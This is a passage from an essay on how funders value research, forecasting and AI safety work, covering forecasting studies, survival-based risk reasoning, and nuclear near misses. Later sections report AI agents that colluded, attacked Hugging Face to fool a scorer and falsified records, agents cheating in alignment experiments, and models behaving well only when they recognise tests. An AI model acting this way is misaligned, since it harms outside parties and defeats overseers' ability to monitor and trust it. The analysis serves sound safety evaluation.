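Coefficient Giving's equivalent team for global health has continued. The former leader said a separate team works better in that field because its members can study unfamiliar research and build quantitative models. Rethink Priorities also still does this work, and its chief executive, Davis, has appealed for more flexible funding.

### Missing or unused

The complaint that too little of this research exists predates the closures. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a Forum post from around 2020, scored the movement out of ten on five kinds of work. It gave 5 for basic investigations of many causes, 0 for working out what people with different moral views should prioritize, 2 for advice to people with political power or media influence rather than money, 1 for evidence about poverty beyond what randomized trials can test, and 6 for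 practical research on the long-term future. The total was 14 out of 50.

One person gave these marks based on impressions from published plans, without talking to most of the organisations. Some would be higher now. Rethink Priorities' fund uses a model that combines 14 worldviews, so the second mark can no longer be 0, and Coefficient Giving has since moved into lead exposure and other areas of public policy. The advice for people with power rather than money still seems limited.

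The post's writer observed that bed nets and AI research were still at the top of everyone's list after nearly a decade, and took this as a sign that nobody had done the research. A sceptic could instead conclude that people had done some of it and it had changed nothing. Coefficient Giving's experience with catastrophic risks fits the sceptic's reading, because the funder employed its own team to do the work and still found little use for it.

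Research can be valuable even if it rarely changes a decision. The leader with the hens would change her mind only once in 100 times after learning the truth, but the information was still worth 27% of her budget. *Doing Prioritization Better* puts Open Philanthropy's grants at about $750 million a year. The roughly $4 million spent on comparing causes and working across them would pay for itself if it made those grants 0.6% more effective.

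But most of that money belongs to programmes that have hired staff and made commitments to grantees. If only a tenth of it could move between causes, the research would have to make that tenth nearly 6% more effective. If the funder also followed the advice only 30% of the time, the advice would have to be about 19% better than her current choices. Causes may well differ by more than that, but the researchers still have to find the difference and be right about it, and the optimizer's curse makes being right harder than it looks.

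The sceptic's case is strongest against research that ranks broad causes for specialists who have already chosen one. It is weaker in global health, where researchers can use a common measure to show a funder that money does more good on one problem than on another. Foundational research is harder to judge because an idea may take decades to affect grants. Seven years was a short trial for an institute that set out to interest academics in a new field. Some funders may also prefer to wait, hoping that AI systems will soon do such research more cheaply.

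The complaint acknowledged much of this difficulty. A funder with its own researchers can act on what they find, and 80,000 Hours can pass its conclusions on to a large audience, but a new independent group has to do the research and then persuade somebody to use it. Let's Fund, a small research group, had produced useful work but struggled to show that the work had moved any money. The post suggested that a large funder commit in advance to using a new group's research, as a cheap test of demand.

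## Which questions about AI risk are worth paying to answer

A funder who has settled on AI risk as a cause still has to choose programmes, and the best choice may depend on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose Programme A tests today's AI models for dangerous behaviour, and does 10 units of good if transformative AI comes early but only 2 if it comes late. Programme B pays for doctorates in AI safety, and does 4 units if it comes early and 6 if it comes late. The last column of the table is the EVPI, the expected gain from learning for certain whether transformative AI will come early or late before choosing a programme.

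| Chance of "early" | Programme A | Programme B | With certainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

Knowing for certain when AI will come is worth most to her if she thinks the chance of it coming early is 40%, because the programmes then have equal expected value. At 80% she would back A anyway, so knowing would change her choice only in the one case in five when AI comes late.

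A report can change her probability a lot and still be worth nothing. Suppose she starts at 80%, and a report is equally likely to move her to 60% or 100%. She backs A either way, so she shouldn't pay for it. Now suppose she starts at 45%, and a weaker report is equally likely to move her to 35% or 55%. At 35% she switches to B and gains 0.5 units. She has a half chance of switching, so this report is worth 0.25 units.

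The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, has run two studies to find the questions about AI risk whose answers would most change people's probability estimates. It is harder to tell whether those answers would also change how anyone spends money.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the first study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee began with the "ultimate question", the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would change that probability a lot, and estimated the new probability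 if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree. Each interview took about an hour, and the institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

The team turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken away people's access to basic services or rights on a large scale. Freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year would count, as would keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

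Eight superforecasters gave snap judgments on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. People who knew the worried experts' views stood in for them at this stage. The team then gave a short list of questions to the same eight superforecasters and to 11 experts, and asked them to think much harder about each one. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25%, and the experts at 16.8%.

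To score a question, write U for extinction, C for the event in the question, and p for the person's present probability of U. The score is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), p) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), p)

where D measures how far a new probability q is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The highest possible score for someone who starts at p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which she would get by learning whether AI causes extinction. Dividing a question's score by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. The table shows the average shares for some of the questions.

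| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
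| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

These averages are fragile. Only four to six experts rated each question, and none of the differences between questions in the main survey was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters had an average score of about 0.5%.

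McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the superforecasters who judged it had already helped to screen the institute's questions. The screening also didn't reliably pick out the questions that experts would rate highly. A question that the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the first-round rankings, as a check, came second in the experts' ratings of the 2030 questions.

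### From a score to a decision

McCaslin and colleagues call their score the value of information, but it doesn't account for the decision-maker's options or their payoffs. It can therefore rank a worthless report above a useful one. One report moves the toy funder's probability that AI comes early from 80% to either 60% or 100%, which removes 33% of her uncertainty by their formula but is worth nothing to her. The report that moves her from 45% to either 35% or 55% is worth 0.25 units, though it removes only 3% of her uncertainty.

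A funder who would support AI safety work whenever the risk of extinction exceeded 1% would get little from the experts' most informative questions. If no developer had to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050, the experts' average estimate of the risk would fall from 17% to about 10%, so she would still fund the work. The answer could help her only with a narrower choice, such as how to divide her money between the danger of AI systems seeking power and the danger of people using AI to make pathogens.

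She would also need to know why an answer changes people's estimates of the risk. If no AI system is both capable and aligned by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI. The same answer could therefore be a reason to spend either more or less on alignment research.

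A funder can't pay to find out early whether AI will have killed a million people by 2050, and a yes would come too late for the victims. The question about pathogens is less informative, but its answer depends on what a panel of experts believes, and she could convene one this year. She could also commission forecasts of future events, but a forecast gives her only a small part of the answer. If new research raises the chance of an event from 16% to 20%, her estimate of the risk moves only about 5% as far as it would if the event occurred.

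### Eight weeks of argument

The second study tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could find questions that would narrow their disagreement. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the worried participants. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

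Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The arguments may explain little of even that small convergence, since many participants gave other reasons for changing their forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond.

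The groups looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The institute scored these partly by how much they should reduce disagreement. It measured disagreement by how much each person would gain from adopting the other's probability if the other were right, and compared this with what it would be, on average, once the answer was known. For the median pair, one of the best questions should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

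One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who had little faith in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if no such model were found, because years of progress would have passed without one. A funder can pay for those tests, so this question is a better use of money than most of the others in the conditional trees.

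The institute points out that if a single question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. These groups also differed mainly about what happens after 2030. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

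One reader commenting on the results thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence against the worried group. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, he said, and this one had failed to persuade people with a good record of prediction. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no example of one. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows whether people who predict short-term events well can also predict events 75 years away.

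A funder who doesn't know which group of forecasters to trust can learn more from a question than either group expects to. In the conditional trees survey, the experts gave a 66% chance that by 2030 AI developers or other experts would conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. The superforecasters gave it 32%. Suppose a funder trusts both groups equally and so puts the risk of extinction at about 8.5%. If the event happens, she should trust the experts about twice as much as the superforecasters, and her estimate rises to 11.4%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 5.8%. This calculation counts only what the answer reveals about the forecasters, and it assumes that being right about 2030 is a sign of being right about 2100, which the institute calls an open question.

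### What the forecasters have learned since

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, reports the adversarial collaboration. Most of its questions, and many of those from the conditional trees, have deadlines in 2030, so neither study has had its main test. Counting results before then will favour whichever group expected more to happen, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions and the ultimate question, which stays open until 2100.

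Some forecasters have changed their estimates substantially without waiting for these answers. When McCaslin and colleagues surveyed seven of the superforecasters again in early 2024, their average probability of extinction from AI was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% for the whole group in July 2023. Two people accounted for most of the difference, one going from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five had not changed their estimates. The two may have changed their minds because of what happened between the surveys, or because the second survey made them think through 16 combinations of events.

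Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. But in the same tournament, progress on benchmarks like this one did little to explain why people disagreed about the effects of AI. A surprising answer to a question about benchmarks may therefore be better evidence of how accurate the forecasters are than of how large the risk is.

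Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, made a similar assessment in April 2026 in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He said that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, though not in every area, and that the evidence on their forecasts of AI's adoption, social effects and risks was less clear. The institute now tracks experts' forecasts over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and hopes to use it to identify the people who predict AI best. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in industry and policy expected the transformative effects that leaders of AI laboratories often predict. This makes it harder to test the two views fairly against each other.

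The most useful thing the panel can do for a funder may be to identify which forecasters to trust. A better estimate for one question helps with the few grants that depend on it, but a reliable group of forecasters could help with many, provided the panel finds them before the grants are decided.

### What Open Philanthropy got for its money

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for both of the institute's studies. In 2023 it also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. A contest like this can attract arguments that a funder's staff would not have thought of, but they are worth paying for only if some of the funder's grants depend on the answer.

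The clearest public evidence that forecasts changed a grant comes from the 2022 tournament. Its forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Rosenberg says that this prediction, and the finding that benchmarks did little to explain the disagreement, partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. He also says that Coefficient Giving's public write-up cites the tournament, and that the institute has done commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants.

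This is decent evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much money would have gone elsewhere without the tournament, or whether the new benchmarks did more good than other grants would have. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier paper on forecasting, claimed that even modest gains in information about the next one to five years would save a massive number of lives in expectation. That could be true, but only if someone acts on the information.

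According to a commenter on the April post, Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy was granting roughly $750 million a year, so the fund would pay for itself by making the other grants about 2% more effective. A smaller improvement would be enough if the forecasts also helped governments and AI companies make better decisions.

### The case for stopping

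Rosenberg was replying to a post by someone who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that they had little to show for it, whereas other causes had results such as hens out of cages, lives saved by bed nets and laws on AI. He said that forecasting was a tool without a clear problem to solve, and that it had become part of the movement's culture because it was fun. He accepted that it had once been a reasonable long shot, but argued that funders who back long shots have to stop funding those that fail.

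He also thought that if forecasts were so useful, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools.

Several people who work in forecasting agreed with much of this. One works at the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, and he corrected the post's claim that the centre had received millions in funding. But he thought that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. He would have preferred to spend it on helping institutions make decisions. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, doubted that more precision was worth paying for, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

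The toy funder example supports his view. Near the tipping point of 40%, the two programmes do almost equal good, so a small error does little harm. If the true chance is 42% and the funder backs B because she thinks it is 39%, she loses 0.2 units out of 5.36. Well away from 40%, an error of that size wouldn't change her choice, so she would lose nothing. The much larger gap between 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration could change many decisions. But one sceptic in that study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance.

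The Founders Pledge grantmaker still saw a use for forecasting inside institutions. People he had interviewed about a recent grant thought the forecasts mattered less than the work of producing them, which made staff choose useful questions and state their disagreements. They may well be right, but this is a reason to pay for forecasting within an organisation that has a decision to make, and gives little reason to pay for a public platform.

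Rosenberg defended the institute by saying that most of its influence is confidential. He said its work had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models, and that it had advised senior US national security officials. He compared it to think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also diffuse, but conceded that the institute's impact had fallen far short of his hopes. He added that AI might soon make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper, which would let policy researchers ask exactly the question they needed.

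Another commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* observed that Rosenberg's defence rested mostly on examples about AI. He concluded that funders should judge the institute against other work on AI safety, which is a higher bar than other forecasting projects. Rosenberg broadly agreed, and said the institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders and lets them judge the value. That is better than nothing, but those funders chose to back the institute and may be slow to conclude they were wrong.

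The post is right that forecasters should have to show results, but wrong to compare their work with helping hens or giving out bed nets. Forecasts, like Rethink Priorities' reports, do good only by changing other people's choices, so funders should check whether any choices changed. If funders write down beforehand which grant they would make at each probability, they may find that a forecast isn't worth buying.

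The author also argued that asking three smart people is often better than running a market, particularly for distant events, because traders don't want to tie up their money for years. An economist who helps run the Social Science Prediction Platform replied that asking three smart people is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting shows how to do it well. She said that averaging even five forecasts gives much of the benefit of a crowd, and that averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60% in her team's work. If so, a funder with a specific question can get a good answer cheaply and has little need to maintain a platform.

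Commenters also reported that Coefficient Giving had recently closed its Forecasting Fund. One expected this to improve the grants, because forecasting projects would now have to compete for funding with other work in the programmes they were meant to help. The author welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting. Neither side could cite a randomized trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though the economist is planning one.

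## Judging AI safety work when the catastrophe is never observed

A funder of AI safety work will want to know later whether it did any good. GiveWell can compare parts of Bauchi that received rehydration solution with parts that were still waiting, and the gambler at the slot machines sees what each one pays. Neither kind of evidence is available for work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe hasn't happened, and if it did, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

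### What a safe year teaches

Suppose a programme either cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% or does nothing. The chance of a safe year is 99.5% if it works and 99% if it doesn't, so n safe years multiply the odds that it works by (0.995/0.99)^n.

| Safe years | Factor in favour of "it works" | Chance that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 51.3% |
| 50 | 1.29 | 56.3% |
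| 100 | 1.65 | 62.3% |
| 457 | 10 | 90.9% |

Waiting can't give the funder a reason to stop, either. Each safe year is slight evidence for the programme, and the only evidence against it would be a catastrophe, which would come too late to change a grant. Watching for catastrophes therefore has no value to her if she already backs the programme, because it will never change her decision. If she has turned the programme down, ten safe years would change her mind only if she was already almost persuaded.

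Safe years are stronger evidence about whether a safety programme works when the risk is high. If the programme would cut a yearly risk of 10% to 5%, ten safe years are 1.7 times as likely if it works as if it doesn't. But they are also evidence that the risk was never 10%, so survival can't show whether the programme worked or the danger was small. The chance of surviving ten years is 60% if the programme halved a 10% yearly risk, and 99% if the yearly risk was 0.1% all along.

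### Whether survivors see a biased record

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that past survival is a worse guide to risk than it looks, because only survivors can examine the record. They imagine a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one that people survive, and 45 end in extinction. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors contain an eruption, or one in 11, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times higher. The ratio grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier, and they conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that nobody could survive.

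Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because the 5.5 leaves out the evidence that survivors get from having survived. Suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among survivors, that record is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. But people were 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the record and their survival favour 1 in 11 by 72 to 1, exactly the ratio that one head in 11 tosses would give if the question were a coin's chance of landing heads.

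Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout and would exist whether or not the volcano erupted. She has the same evidence about eruptions as the survivors, so he thinks she should reach the same answer. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects on different grounds, arguing that the effect appears only under a particular choice of who counts as an observer, and disappears if people treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers.

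Thomas has the better argument, but it makes little difference to the funder. Ten safe years favour her programme by a factor of 1.05 if Thomas is right, and by a factor of 1 if the shadow completely cancels the evidence from survival. Ćirković and colleagues were also writing mainly about natural risks, such as asteroids, whose record goes back millions of years. Most of AI's safe years passed before any system could have caused a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence about the next ten on either view.

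### Near misses

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a funder can learn from them sooner. Suppose there is one near miss a year on average without a working safety programme, 1 in 100 becomes a catastrophe, and a working programme would halve the number of near misses. Over ten years, the funder should expect five near misses if the programme works and ten if it doesn't. If she counts five, the odds that it works rise by a factor of 4.6.

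This assumes that the programme prevents dangerous near misses as often as harmless ones, and that people keep reporting them. A programme would look successful if it made staff afraid to report near misses, and it might look like a failure if it improved monitoring and so found more of them.

People who study nuclear war have relied on near misses for decades. The engineer Martin Hellman compares the years of nuclear deterrence to 66 tosses of a coin that always landed on tails, meaning peace. The results alone don't show how heavily the coin favours tails. Hellman contrasts the views of two former US defence secretaries on this question, the more confident James Schlesinger and the more worried Robert McNamara. Tosses that teetered on edge before falling would support McNamara's view. The coin clearly teetered during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the odds of war were, by President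 Kennedy's later estimate, between one in three and even.

Turning such cases into a probability is much harder. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to war, but does not estimate the risk because that would take more analysis than one paper could hold. If each incident had carried a one in three chance of war, the chance of getting through all 60 would have been about 1 in 37 billion. At 1 in 100 each, it would have been 55%. Most of the incidents must have been far less dangerous than Kennedy thought the Cuban crisis was, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of the risk.

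False alarms show the difficulty more starkly. According to Vice, there were 43 to 255 a year between 1977 and 1983, so the total over those seven years was between 301 and 1,785. None led to war. When something has never happened in N trials, 3/N is a rough 95% upper limit on its chance per trial. That gives 1% per alarm for the lower total and 0.17% for the higher. Multiplying each limit by the matching number of alarms a year gives 43% a year in both cases, the same limit that seven years without war would give with no data on alarms. Counting alarms improves the estimate only if we also know how close each one came to causing war.

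In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the steps between a false alarm and a launch, and noted that there is little public data on how often false alarms occur. Their median estimate for accidental war between the United States and Russia was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

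Even a well-documented near miss can support opposite conclusions. If an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, that may show that the safeguards worked or that peace depended on one officer's judgement. An investigator can make progress by asking how many other safeguards would still have had to fail for war to start.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

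Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale as far as the investigators could tell.

These 700 agents are closer to one observation than to 700, because they influenced each other and shared a developer and a test. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their main message board when the attack began soon joined in. A funder would learn far more from a second incident at another company than from another 700 agents in this one.

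How much the incident should change her estimate depends on how she thinks a catastrophe would happen. Suppose she thinks it would take four steps: agents knowingly exceed their limits, they cooperate in doing so, they keep control when people try to stop them, and the harm becomes permanent. If she had given these steps chances of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, her estimate would have been 0.2%. After July she might raise the first two chances to 90% and 60%, which would bring her estimate to 1.08%, more than five times as high.

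She has less reason to change the last two. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, though OpenAI said the compromise of its own systems continued after that. The agents were also trying to deceive a scorer rather than people, and they left an enormous amount of evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, changed her mind by much more. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other and their efforts to falsify records. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent cheating on a test, and she felt that July's incident was more than halfway from that to an AI takeover. A commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't explain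 why so many agents joined in.

Cotra also warned that later groups of agents may hide what they do better, so there might not be another warning this clear. If she is right, a year without reported incidents could mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that nobody has found the latest case.

The investigation left out the questions a funder most needs answered. By agreement with OpenAI, METR didn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*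 reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. At that price, plus staff time, an investigation into causes would be worth the money to a funder with $20 million to give if it made her grants a few per cent better.

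A higher estimate of the risk raises the value of every programme that removes a given share of it, so it doesn't help her choose between them. The details favour work on isolation, monitoring and investigation, where the failures occurred. OpenAI has strong reasons to pay for better isolation but less reason to pay for outsiders to investigate its mistakes, so her money may do more good funding those investigations.

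### Testing one link at a time

Researchers can also test part of a programme without waiting for anything to go wrong. In Bauchi, for example, GiveWell decided to measure how many children used the rehydration solution rather than how many died.

A programme that monitors AI agents works only if the monitor flags dangerous behaviour, somebody reads the flag, that person is willing to stop the agent, and the agent then stops. A tester can plant harmless imitations of a failure and measure the success rate of each step. If the rates at one company are 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, it stops 32% of failures. A monitor that flags 90% raises this to 58%. At a second company, where staff read only one flag in ten but the other rates are the same, the same monitor raises the share from 4% to 7%. A funder who tested only the new monitor would see it flag 90% of failures at both companies.

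Multiplying the rates assumes that whatever makes one step hard doesn't also affect the later steps. An agent skilled enough to get past the monitor most of the time may also be better at misleading the person who reads the flags. Planted failures are a poor guide to such an agent unless the testers make them as hard to catch as the agent's own.

### When the marker improves and the patient doesn't

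A proxy outcome is something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe. Doctors have long used proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, found that patients taking some of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

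Doctors could discover this because they could count deaths. AI safety researchers have benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, but no count of catastrophes to check them against.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report one of the strongest results on such proxies so far. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they used. They had AI agents work as researchers on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model, testing them and seeing their scores on three to five benchmarks. A method didn't count if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

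For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They improved results on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool that puts a model through invented scenarios over several turns. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' entry was the best of about 150.

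Picking the highest-scoring of 150 methods leads to the optimizer's curse, in which the winner's score tends to be inflated by luck. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Some agents seem to have exploited this. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported. The main result is believable because the unseen benchmark and Petri provide a check on lucky scores.

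The study also shows the problem with the heart drugs on a small scale. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods for reducing models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse on Petri. Using several different proxies worked much better than using one. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

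In another experiment, an AI agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence because the agent was working to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

A funder should become more confident that AI agents can cheaply reduce failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the computing power for training. At the rate they paid, eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. Grants for people to do the same work therefore look less attractive, while grants for people to find unknown failures and design good tests for them look more attractive.

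Her estimate of catastrophic risk should fall much less. For example, suppose a method closes half of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. She might think there is a 40% chance that the gain carries over to the situations she fears, a 50% chance that it makes no difference there, and a 10% chance that it does equal harm by making the failure harder to spot. The expected improvement in those situations is then 15% of the gap, compared with 50% on the benchmark.

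Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that some failures may appear only when agents work for days. July's incident was a failure of that kind. The study covered ten failures, including cheating and deception, but it tested one model at a time, not 1,200 agents working together.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn about automated research that has no benchmark to show whether it succeeded. Even if no AI system sabotages it, the work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. The funder should give less weight to a persuasive result from that kind of research than to the benchmark results.

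### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests provide weaker evidence if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. The table shows what a funder should believe after 50 tests with no misbehaviour, if she began with a 50% chance that the model was unsafe.

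| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes all 50 | Chance that a model with a clean record is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 61% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

More tests would help in the middle two rows, where the model recognises each test by chance, but they help much less if it can recognise the testers' whole approach. If there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model can recognise every test the testers can write, no number of passed tests can lower the chance that the model is unsafe below about 17%.

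Training can make this worse, because a method that taught a model to recognise tests would raise its score without making it safer. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. They also want researchers to develop tests that models can't easily recognise.

A failure is still informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, because such a model has every reason to pass. The agents in July knew they were being tested, but they attacked a real company.

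### Asking experts about the missing step

Some steps in the funder's chain have no near misses, tests or proxies, so she has to rely on judgement there. The forecasting studies asked people for the chance of extinction, which combines every step in one number. She could instead ask experts about one step at a time, such as how likely a company would be to regain control if its agents had secretly taken over its monitoring. Experts know more about a question like that, and she can see which steps they disagree on.

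Cotra's post shows why the wording matters. Some readers took "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, which is not a probability, to mean that a takeover could happen within six months. After she added an explanation, one commenter understood her to mean that within six months agents will probably be capable of the first step, running secretly inside an AI company. In a structured process, each expert would have separately estimated the chance of that step by a given date before they discussed it.

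The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The funder could write such questions about what happened in July, using details that investigators have established but most experts haven't read. Good answers would show that an expert understands how present agents behave, but not that she can predict how far more capable agents will behave.

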